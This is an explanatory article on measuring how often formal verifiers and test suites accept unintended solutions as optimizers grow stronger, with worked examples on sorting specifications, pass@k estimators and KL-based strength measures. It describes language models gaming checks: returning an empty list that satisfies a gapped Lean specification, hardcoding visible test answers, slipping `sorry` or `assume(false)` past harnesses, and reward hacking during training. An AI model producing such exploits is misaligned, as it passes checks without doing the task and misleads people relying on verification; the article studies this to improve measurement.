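# Measuring Optimizer Strength and Unintended-Solution Rates in Formal Search

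## What is being measured, and why a verified solution can be the wrong one

Formal search generates candidate programs, proofs or designs until a mechanical checker confirms that one meets a written specification. Engineers use it to get software with a mathematical guarantee, and language models now do much of the generating. Typically, the model writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct. If the checker rejects the pair, the model receives the error message and tries again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with nine models in *A benchmark for vericoding*, mostly with five attempts per task. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks written for a tool called Dafny and on 27% of those written for another called Lean.

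Such a search involves a requirement, a specification, an optimizer, and a verifier. The requirement is what the program is for, and it may be held in someone's head or written in ordinary prose. The specification restates the requirement in a formal language. The optimizer produces and selects candidates; it may be an enumerator that runs through short programs in order, a solver, a language model, or an agent built around a language model. The verifier compares each candidate only with the specification, not with the requirement, and accepts or rejects it. A candidate that passes is an accepted solution, and an accepted solution that fails the requirement is an unintended solution.

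### What the tools do, and what "verified" certifies

Lean is a programming language and an interactive theorem prover. The user or the model states a theorem, for instance that a function meets a specification. They then build a proof out of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into smaller goals. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

Dafny automates more of the work. A programmer writes a method with `requires` clauses, which define the valid inputs, and `ensures` clauses, which state what must be true of the output, and adds hints such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). Dafny translates these into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula true. For example, x = 2 makes "x > 0 and x > 1" true, but no value makes "x > 1 and x < 0" true. To verify a method,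 Dafny gives the solver a formula that amounts to "some valid input violates an `ensures` clause", and the method verifies if the solver shows that no such input exists. Solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer, and Donaldson (2026) describes proofs that stop working after someone renames an identifier. Because many correct programs fail to verify, a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

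*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to express exactly what acceptance means. Let $R$ be the input-output pairs that the requirement allows and $S$ the pairs that the specification allows. Verifying a program $p$ establishes that $(x, p(x)) \in S$ for every input $x$ that the specification treats as valid, including inputs that nobody has tested. But the user wanted $(x, p(x)) \in R$, which verification guarantees only if every pair in $S$ is also in $R$ and the specification treats as valid every input that the requirement does. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, because it checks the program against that specification.

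A specification can therefore leave a gap because its postcondition is too weak or its precondition is too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification with both faults, which a language model wrote for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The postcondition covers only lowercase input, and even then it requires only that the output be some capital letter. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method should handle. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the method against this specification, and would have accepted one that turned every lowercase letter into Q. It also accepted the empty specification `ensures true`.

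In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) counted how often a formal verifier accepts a program after proving very little about it. They reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Of those, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. For the programs without a clause, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about what they compute. The 99.1% acceptance rate is therefore no evidence that the programs are correct, although Vempaty and colleagues are careful to say that this does not make them wrong.

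### A sorting specification with a clause missing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of integers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, meaning $out[i] \le out[j]$ for all positions $i < j$.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this condition. The empty list has no positions, so no pair of positions can be out of order. A verifier that accepts this program is working correctly. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] also passes.

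The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input: every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. Given [3, 1, 2], the empty list now fails, since 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) has both conditions in a single line, `ensures isSorted(a[..]) && isPermutation(a[..], old(a[..]))`, where `old` refers to the array before the method ran. (That version sorts an array in place. An array cannot shrink, so without the permutation clause the cheap trick would be to fill it with zeros.)

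Proving that a sort's output is a permutation of its input can be hard, which helps explain why people leave this clause unproved. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes student groups who had to implement and verify two sorting algorithms. Apart from the groups whose specifications contradicted themselves, every group could prove that the output was sorted. They had the most trouble proving the permutation clause.

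A similar failure occurred in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. Task LC0033 asks, in Lean, for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order, and a language model got the proof checker to accept the empty list. The specification did have a membership clause, which required that a value be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, no value is in it or occurs once in it, so both sides of the condition are false for every value and the equivalence holds. The clause looks right on a quick reading, which is presumably why it stayed in the benchmark.

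LC0033 came from *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark that adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three language-model agents to audit all 161 problems and found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80. The benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted the findings. An erroneous specification is not always exploitable, since one that demands too much rejects correct programs instead of admitting wrong ones. The best figure for overly weak specifications alone is roughly 9%, from Bursuc and colleagues, who inspected five random successes per language and data source and judged another 15% of the specifications to be poor translations of their originals.

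### Exploited gaps, faulty checks and welcome surprises

The empty-list program exploits a gap in the specification. It meets every stated requirement and its proof is valid, but the author left out the permutation clause. Adding that clause closes the gap.

A faulty check can also accept a program that does not satisfy even the written specification. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny or Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) the statement `assume(false)` introduces a falsehood from which anything follows. A harness that fails to reject these will count unproved programs as verified, so Bursuc and colleagues screened for them, and also stopped models from replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. The verifier itself can also have bugs. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 9 open and 74 closed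 issues under the label "false" for the proof assistant Agda, each tracking a way to prove a contradiction. Donaldson and his collaborators found bugs of this kind in commercial tools that hardware firms use to sign off designs, though he has doubts about how much danger such bugs pose in practice. All of these faults have to be fixed in the checker or the harness, because adding clauses to the specification does not prevent them.

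Some solutions are merely surprising. Someone who expects a sorting program to compare elements may get one that counts how often each integer occurs and writes the integers out in order. The program satisfies both clauses of the specification and it sorts, so it would be a mistake to count it as unintended because it surprised the specification's author.

By the definition above, a program that fails the requirement is unintended whether it was accepted because of a gap in the specification or a faulty check. The two causes still need separate tallies, because patching the harness can reduce the number of `sorry` proofs without changing the specifications. Sosso and colleagues also found 13 further CLEVER entries in which the plain-language description allowed a valid reading different from the one in the reference. Because the requirement is ambiguous in such cases, whoever labels the solutions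 needs a rule for them before the search starts.

### Whether the rate moves with strength

Does the rate of unintended solutions rise, fall or stay level as the optimizer gets stronger? "Stronger" may mean more samples, a longer search, a larger space of candidate programs or a better model, and "rate" may mean any of several fractions. The question makes sense before these definitions are settled, but the choice of definitions matters a good deal.

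The sorting example suggests why the unintended-solution rate could either fall or rise as optimizers get stronger. An optimizer must find loop invariants to prove that an insertion sort produces ascending order, but it needs none to prove this of the empty list. Bursuc and colleagues observed that models write implementations easily but struggle with the proofs, so a weak optimizer may return the empty list because that is all it can verify. A stronger one can verify a real sort, which would lower the rate. But the gap in LC0033 is not obvious, and a weak optimizer might never find it. An optimizer that tries more candidates, or reasons better about what the clause permits, is more likely to find it, which would raise the rate. The two effects might also cancel. Reasoning alone can't determine the net effect, so it has to be measured.

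A measurement at one optimizer strength does not show how the rate of unintended solutions changes with strength either. In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own pipeline, which does require a postcondition tied to the specification, and ran the verified Rust programs on hidden tests. On one benchmark 11.48% of the programs failed, and on another 14.82% did. Some failures may come from a bad test or from translation into Rust rather than from a weak specification. Both rates are for one model in one configuration, and measuring how the rate changes would require running the same tasks and checks at several strengths.

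The measurement also needs a fixed specification. In that pipeline the model writes the specification too, so a stronger model changes both the gap between specification and intent and the search for that gap. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for incorrect programs and verification still succeeded, it was usually because the faulty code had misled the model, rather than because the specification was merely too weak.

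Some proposals for AI safety depend on whether unintended solutions become more common as optimizers improve. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to carry a quantitative guarantee built from a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that certifies the system against the specification, relative to the model. The AI system, which is the optimizer in the terms used above, may stay opaque. If unintended solutions do become more common as optimizers improve, the guarantee is least useful for the systems that most need it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial gap between the specified and the intended is hard to avoid, and they ask for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure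 to optimize further. This removes the reason to keep optimizing once a solution is accepted, but the accepted solution can still be unintended, as when a program satisfies the ascending-order condition completely by returning the empty list. The world model raises the same difficulty. They illustrate its uncertainty with a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, so that a verified policy behaves as specified with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The bound requires $\epsilon$ to hold for the policies that the search selects, and a strong search may select a policy precisely because the model is wrong about it.

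### Tests as a stand-in for an incomplete specification

Much of the evidence comes from programs checked by test suites rather than proofs, because tests make the experiments easier to set up. An experiment needs an incomplete specification for the optimizer to work against and a stricter check, hidden from the optimizer, to show which accepted solutions are unintended. The experimenter can get both from one test suite by showing the optimizer some of the tests and withholding the rest. With formal proofs, the stricter check is a complete reference specification for every task. An expert has to write each one, and the CLEVER audit shows how often experts make mistakes.

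A test suite is a specification of a kind, one that fixes the right outputs for a finite list of inputs and leaves all others free. A formal specification constrains the output on every valid input, but perhaps only slightly. Their gaps therefore have different shapes. Take three tests for the sorting task, with inputs [3, 1, 2], [5, 5] and the empty list:

| Program | Ascending order only | Ascending order and permutation | Three tests |
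|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Stores the three test answers, otherwise returns the input unchanged | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Stores the three test answers, otherwise returns the empty list | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Counts each integer and writes them out in order | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A single ordinary test catches the empty-list program, which satisfies the formal condition on every input. The formal condition catches the program that stores answers and returns every other input unsorted. Each kind of check also catches faults that the other misses in practice. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports method bodies that verified even though tests revealed weak or missing postconditions. The third row shows a problem with simply combining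 the two kinds of check.

The difference in shape affects how far a trend measured on tests carries over to a formal verifier. An optimizer can store answers only if it can see or guess the tests, which is why Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from their models. A formal specification has no answers to store, so the optimizer has to find an output that the clauses fail to exclude and then prove that it meets them. Tests require no proof, so they don't involve the effort that makes the empty list attractive to a weak optimizer. An unintended-solution rate that rises with optimizer strength on test suites might rise more slowly under a verifier, or fall.

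Using tests as the hidden check is also likely to undercount unintended solutions, because any that passes every hidden test counts as a good one. Agarwal and colleagues used tests to judge model-written specifications and found that measured success dropped steadily as they added more tests and more varied ones. Inputs that human competitors had devised to break one another's programs exposed faults that the official tests missed.

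## Choosing a measure of optimizer strength

Testing whether unintended solutions become more common with a stronger optimizer requires choosing a quantity to increase, called the dose. The usual candidates are the number of samples, the number of search steps, total compute, the size of the candidate space, reasoning effort, the size or capability of the model, and the amount of reinforcement learning against the verifier. These quantities affect the search in different ways. For example, taking more samples draws more programs from the same distribution, whereas using a larger or further-trained model changes the distribution.

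### What each dose changes

The simplest measure of optimizer strength is the number of samples, $k$. The experimenter draws $k$ independent candidates for a task, and the verifier checks each one. If the verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of everything the model writes for that task, the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates passes is $1-(1-a)^k$, a quantity known as pass@k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) took $k$ up to 10,000 on several sets of problems, including a set of 130 mathematics problems in Lean. On competitive programming problems, where tests check the solutions, the small model Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The model was the same throughout, but more samples gave its rare successes more chances to appear. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence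 some probability would solve everything, so success at a large $k$ reflects the number of attempts as much as the model's ability. Varying $k$ requires no extra sampling, because one batch of 10,000 samples also gives the result for every smaller $k$.

Search steps differ from samples because each attempt depends on the ones before it. In the loop that Bursuc and colleagues ran, the model received error messages from earlier attempts, so its fifth attempt came from a different distribution than its first. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which uses tests and no formal verifier, separates an inner agent that writes the code from an outer loop that decides which version to work on next. One of its loops repeatedly revises a single version, another also keeps the best-scoring version so far, and a third branches like a tree. The visible tests give these loops a graded score,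 so a version that passes 40 of 59 tests is a better starting point than one that passes 10. A verifier that returns only yes or no gives the loop no way to rank failed versions. A step count therefore means little without a description of the loop and its feedback.

An optimizer may also use far fewer steps than it is allowed. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where language models try to improve the software that surrounds another model, the median optimizer made 8 calls, 4% of its allowance, but used 82% of the test cases it was allowed. The call limit hardly constrained the search, so it would be a poor variable to plot results against.

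Total compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used across all attempts, or the money spent on them. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, at equal FLOPs. The smaller model always solved more of the Lean problems and more of two sets of mathematical word problems, while the larger one almost always solved more of the competitive programming problems. They call FLOPs a crude measure of cost, partly because it ignores the efficiency of running repeated samples in large batches. Compute has another drawback as a measure of optimizer strength, because it can go toward more samples, longer reasoning or a bigger model, and these may affect unintended solutions differently.

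The candidate space is the set of programs or proofs that the optimizer can express and try. An enumerator whose language has no list constants cannot answer the sorting task by writing down the empty list or [1, 2, 3], however many samples it draws. Adding constants to the language makes both answers available. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) proves that if one class of policies contains another, the evaluator's worst overestimate is at least as large in the larger class as in the smaller, where a policy gives each possible output a probability. Wahi also distinguishes what a method can represent from what a particular optimizer discovers. A larger space takes longer to search, so an optimizer with a fixed budget may never find the exploits that the larger space makes possible.

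Reasoning effort is how much a model reasons before it commits to a candidate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call this serial scaling, in contrast to parallel scaling, which draws many outputs at once. Raising it leaves the weights unchanged but changes the distribution of candidates, because each follows a longer chain of reasoning. Developers' settings such as "high" don't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning, so the number of tokens generated is a better record.

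When an experiment varies the model, parameter count is an obvious measure of optimizer strength within one model family. It doesn't rank models from different developers, so experimenters often use a general benchmark instead. Zhao and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and describe it as a coarse proxy.

In reinforcement learning against the verifier, the verdict is the reward, and each training step makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. Because all tasks share the same weights, an exploit rewarded on one task can become more common on others. *SimHack* (2026) measures optimizer strength in training steps and tracks the proportions of correct, hacking and other outputs over the course of 325 training runs.

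### Strength in bits

A common unit would make these doses easier to compare. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

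If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and only 4 are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimizer has exerted 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good. This calculation assumes that all outcomes are equally likely without optimization, though Yudkowsky allows any other baseline measure. Commenters objected that the formula omits the number of trials. One of them later distinguished power, which is visible in the outcome, from effort, which depends on how the search runs. Under this formula, an enumerator that takes a week gets the same score as a model that takes a second if both find the same program.

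For a language model, the natural baseline is the model's own distribution, $p$. If selection turns $p$ into a new distribution $q$, the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$. This is the average, under $q$, of the log of the factor by which selection multiplied each output's probability. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

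Best-of-n selection draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. When no two outputs have the same score, its divergence takes a few lines to derive. Replace each candidate's score by its rank $u$, the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. To a good approximation, if each single output is rare, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such numbers has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

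$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That comes to 2.0 bits at $n=10$ and 5.2 bits at $n=100$. It grows slowly with $n$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats (about 14.4 bits) would take an $n$ of around 60,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this formula to measure optimizer strength. Their evaluator was a learned reward model, a network that scores answers, rather than a set of tests or a formal verifier. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. Then they selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold score. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, so it rose and then fell as $d$ increased. They chose this form using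 data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and took far more divergence to improve or damage the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization, and a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

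Many papers had treated the formula as exact, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) states it as a theorem. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, scored so that 1 is better. At best, selection always returns 1, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate only when each output is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice in $n$ draws.

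The measured strength also depends on the choice of divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to several alternatives. One swaps the two distributions in the KL formula, which gives $n - 1 - \ln n$ nats, or about 136 bits at $n=100$ instead of 5.2. Sriraman and Block prefer a measure based on how much of the target distribution falls on outputs that are at least $M$ times less likely under the original model. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the divergence and the baseline.

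### The cap for a pass/fail verifier

The two-output model of Beirami and colleagues behaves like a verifier that accepts half of all candidates. The same reasoning works for any acceptance rate and gives an upper bound on how much selection a verifier can do.

Let the verifier accept a fraction $a$ of the model's candidates on one task. Draw $n$ of them and return an accepted one if there is any. The returned candidate is then an accepted one with probability $c = 1-(1-a)^n$. Because the verdict is only pass or fail, it gives no reason to prefer one accepted candidate to another, so their relative odds stay as they were in the model's own distribution. The same goes for the rejected ones. All that selection changes is the total probability of acceptance, from $a$ to $c$, and the divergence is

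$$c\log_2\frac{c}{a} + (1-c)\log_2\frac{1-c}{1-a}.$$

As $n$ grows, $c$ approaches 1, the second term vanishes, and the first approaches $-\log_2 a$. If the verifier accepts one candidate in a hundred, this limit is about 6.6 bits, and more draws cannot raise the divergence above it. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same number, because all accepted outcomes rank equally and together make up a fraction $a$ of the baseline. Beirami and colleagues show that sampling until the first acceptance has a divergence of exactly $-\log_2 a$ and takes $1/a$ draws on average.

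| Draws | Best-of-n bound (bits) | Verifier accepts 50% (bits) | Verifier accepts 1% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 |

Labeling the axis with the general formula would overstate the selection applied. At 10,000 draws the formula gives nearly 12 bits, but the verifier applied only 1 bit of selection on the easy task and 6.6 bits on the hard one.

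So if 20% of the accepted candidates on some task are unintended, the first accepted candidate has a 20% chance of being unintended, whether it arrives on the third draw or the three-thousandth. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a solution but doesn't change the chance that the solution is unintended.

The overall share of unintended solutions can still change a lot across a set of tasks. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all candidates on an easy task, and 2% of those it accepts are unintended. On a hard task, it accepts one in a thousand, and 40% of those are unintended. With one draw per task, nearly all accepted solutions come from the easy task, so about 2% are unintended. With 1,000 draws per task, the easy task is almost certainly solved and the hard one is solved 63% of the time, so about 17% of returned solutions are unintended. This share rises only because the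 extra draws make the hard task more likely to be solved, while the model, the specifications and the odds for each draw stay the same.

That increase is real for someone who deploys whatever passes, but it does not by itself show that the search has become better at exploiting a given specification. Checking whether it has requires the acceptance rate and the unintended fraction for each task, not just the totals.

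The cap holds for independent draws from a fixed distribution, chosen only by the verdict. Many practical systems break one of these conditions. Error messages change the distribution from one attempt to the next, and a graded test score can guide a search through versions that all fail. Picking the shortest of several accepted proofs adds further selection, and may well favor unintended solutions if these tend to be short. Reinforcement learning can select even more strongly. If training ends with a model that always writes the same accepted program, which it originally produced once in a million attempts, its divergence from the original model is about 20 bits. If the verifier accepted 1% of the original model's candidates, selecting by the verdict alone would produce a divergence of at most about 6.6 bits.

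### Why equal budgets do not make two models equal

Giving two models the same number of bits, or the same compute, does not hold optimizer strength constant when comparing their unintended solutions. Bits measure the filtering and leave out the model's own ability. If the verifier accepts 1% of a weaker model's candidates and 50% of a stronger model's, sampling until acceptance takes 6.6 bits with the weaker model and 1 bit with the stronger, so a ranking by bits puts the weaker model first.

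A shared baseline does not solve the problem. If all programs up to some length count as equally likely, the acceptable ones make up the same fraction of that space no matter which model finds them. Every accepted program then gets the same score, so the measure cannot distinguish the models.

Two models with the same acceptance rate can have very different rates of unintended solutions. For example, each might get 1% of its sorting programs past the verifier, which gives both the same 6.6-bit cap, but one model's accepted programs might mostly return the empty list while the other's mostly sort correctly.

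Wahi gives a numerical example to show that divergence is a poor measure of exploitation. Three outputs start with probability 1/3 each. All are worthless, but a faulty evaluator awards a point to the second. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a divergence of 0.280 nats and makes the overrated output rarer. Shifting them to 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15 gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but makes the overrated output more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes a more extreme case, in which the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size grows. Policies can then reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in what the score is meant to measure, even with a penalty on divergence.

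A pass/fail verdict can be wrong by at most one point, which rules out that extreme. Under Wahi's bound for limited errors of this kind, the gap between score and true quality can change by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where $M$ is the width of the range of possible errors and $d$ is the divergence in nats. Errors between −1 and 1 give $M=2$. At the 6.6-bit cap, or 4.6 nats, the bound is about 3. The gap can never change by more than 2 anyway, so the number of bits at that cap guarantees nothing about exploitation.

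Comparing optimizers at equal compute works no better. Which of the two Llama models counted as stronger at the same FLOPs depended on the task.

Comparing models at equal $k$ has its own problems, which are well documented in work on reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples, so which model is stronger depends on $k$. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. At large $k$ the easy tasks are all solved, so pass@k depends mainly on the hardest ones, where training that improves average performance can reduce the chance of success. However, some crossings may be artifacts. Original models tend to write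 longer, less focused answers, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that a tight token limit cuts off more of them, which can create a crossing or hide one.

For unintended solutions, the most relevant complication is that pass@k can count correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that the base model often reached correct answers this way on mathematics benchmarks that check only the final answer, which inflated its pass@k. Two models can therefore have the same pass@k but different proportions of sound solutions among those accepted.

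That is also a reason to be cautious about a regularity that Brown and colleagues found. Within a family of models, the curves of problems solved against $\log k$ have similar slopes and differ mostly by a horizontal shift, as if using a larger model multiplied $k$ by a constant. One could use this shift to convert model size into an equivalent number of samples, but the conversion would apply only to acceptance and would not determine how many of the accepted solutions are unintended.

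### Matching the dose to the question

No single scale covers all seven doses, so it is better to choose a measure that suits the question. The most useful distinction is between within-model doses, which leave the weights unchanged, and between-model doses, which change them.

| Dose | Type | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Samples $k$ | within-model | What happens if a user retries until something passes? |
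| Search steps | within-model | What happens if an agent keeps revising in response to feedback? |
| Reasoning effort | within-model | Does more thought per attempt lead to the intended solution or to the gap? |
| Candidate space | within-model, or no model at all | Do new language features or libraries make exploits possible? |
| Model size or capability | between-model | What should a user expect after switching to a better model? |
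| Reinforcement learning against the verifier | between-model | Does training on the verdict spread exploits? |
| Total compute | either | What does a given budget buy? |

An experiment should report at least one within-model dose and one between-model dose, because neither can replace the other. Varying only $k$ cannot show what a better model would write, and on a single task with a pass/fail verifier it cannot change the unintended fraction at all. If only the model varies, it remains unclear whether retrying with the same model could have produced the same change. The best default within-model dose is $k$ because it has the clearest interpretation, with search steps added if the system uses feedback. For the between-model dose, saved checkpoints from one training run give the closest comparison because they share an architecture and starting point. Releases from one developer are the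 next best choice.

The two doses should be crossed, with every model run at several values of $k$ on the same tasks and against the same specifications and verifier. Zhao and colleagues vary both the model and the number of search steps in a single study, though they use tests rather than a formal verifier. *HarnessOpt-Bench* shows what to hold fixed when comparing models. Its comparison of successive GPT and Claude Opus releases gives every model in a series the same starting software to improve, the same budget and the same coding harness. A fixed harness can still favor some models. On the one task where *HarnessOpt-Bench* tried several coding harnesses with every model, the best harness depended on the model, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a second harness if the budget allows.

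## Choosing which rate to report

An experiment that varies the dose needs a rate to plot against it. Suppose a model writes 200 sorting programs, the verifier accepts 20, and 2 of those 20 always return the empty list. The unintended rate is 1% of all programs, or 10% of accepted ones. A user who picked 100 of the 200 programs at random would have a 75% chance of getting at least one empty-list program. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a stronger optimizer can raise one while lowering another.

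### Four rates and what they divide by

The unintended rate per sample is the number of unintended solutions divided by the number of candidates drawn, including those the verifier rejected. It describes the model's output before any selection.

The unintended share is the fraction of accepted solutions that are unintended. It counts the one solution that the search returns for each task, so it is the figure that matters to someone who deploys whatever passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same fraction for a model's single responses in reinforcement learning against a verifier, calling it the "hacked share". The share is undefined when the verifier accepts nothing, and the paper points out that it can fall even while unintended solutions become more common. For example, training might raise intended solutions from 9% of samples to 48% and unintended ones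 from 1% to 2%. The share then falls from 10% to 4%, although the model writes unintended programs twice as often.

The third rate, unintended@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates is both accepted and unintended. It measures how likely a search of that length is to reach the gap in the specification. It is also an upper bound on how often any rule for picking one of the $k$ candidates can return an unintended solution. A search that keeps the shortest accepted program might come close to this bound.

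Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap between visible and hidden scores by subtracting a program's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on visible ones. The gap measures how badly programs fail, whereas the unintended share measures how many fail. Suppose ten programs pass every visible test. If each fails 5% of the hidden tests, the average gap is 5 points and the unintended share is 100%. If one program fails half of the hidden tests and the other nine pass them all, the average gap is again 5 points, but the share is 10%. Because an average can hide a few very bad cases, Zhao and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the gap. A formal verifier gives no partial credit, so the gap has no direct counterpart there.

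| Rate | Counts | Divides by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended per sample | unintended solutions | all candidates | How often does the model write one? |
| Unintended share | returned unintended solutions | returned solutions | How often is a deployed solution wrong? |
| unintended@k | tasks with at least one unintended solution in $k$ draws | all tasks | Can a search of this length find the gap? |
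| Visible–hidden gap | visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | (a difference) | How much does the visible score overstate quality? |

Published rates often differ from these in their unit or their definition of a case. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models on text games, counts a run of several consecutive games as a hack if the model uses an exploit in any of them. Like unintended@k, this rate depends on length, so a 1% chance per game would become 9.6% over ten independent games. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which uses programming problems with tests, separates attempts, in which a program defines its own tests, from strict hacks, in which such a program passes without solving the problem. In one training condition, at every level of difficulty, at least 89% of responses were attempts, but strict hacks were 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third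 of problems than on the easiest, because on easy problems the model usually had a correct solution as well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling results like these into one rate and recommends that papers state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

### Estimating unintended@k from one batch

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k. They drew $n = 200$ programs per task, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and averaged the following over tasks:

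$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the proportion of all sets of $k$ programs, chosen from the $n$, that contain no passing program. The same formula estimates unintended@k when $c$ is instead the number of accepted programs that fail the reference check.

In the sorting example, $n = 200$, $c = 2$ and $k = 100$. A random set of 100 samples misses both empty-list programs with probability $\frac{100}{200} \times \frac{99}{199} = 0.249$, so the estimate of unintended@100 is 75%. Even when unintended solutions are rare per sample, a search of ordinary length can therefore be likely to find one.

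Chen and colleagues show that calculating unintended@100 directly from the observed rate underestimates it on average. For an observed rate of 1%, this calculation gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the true rate is 1% per sample, the true unintended@100 is also 63%. But over many batches of 200 samples, the direct calculation averages only about 55%, while their estimator averages 63%. The direct calculation averages less because the observed rate varies from batch to batch and unintended@100 levels off as the rate rises.

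An estimator that is right on average can still be far off for any single task. One unintended program in the batch gives an estimate of 50%, two give 75% and three give 88%, so only an average over many tasks is informative. Keeping $k$ well below $n$ also helps, and Chen and colleagues stopped at $k = 100$. At $k = n$, the estimate for each task is 1 if the batch contains an unintended program and 0 otherwise.

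The candidates have to be independent, and the sampling settings have to stay fixed. If a search feeds error messages back to the model, its candidates aren't independent, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole search and treat each run as one sample. Fixing the settings involves a tradeoff, because the best temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) can depend on $k$. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for $k = 1$ and 0.8 for $k = 100$. Retuning the temperature at each $k$ gives the best pass rates, but then the points on the curve come from different distributions, and the differences between them no longer reflect the number of samples alone.

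### Why more samples leave the share unchanged on one task

As the cap on selection implies, drawing more samples for one task does not change the chance that the returned solution is unintended. To calculate that chance, let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is accepted and intended, and $q$ the probability that it is accepted and unintended, so the verifier rejects it with probability $1 - p - q$. The search draws up to $k$ independent candidates and returns the first one accepted.

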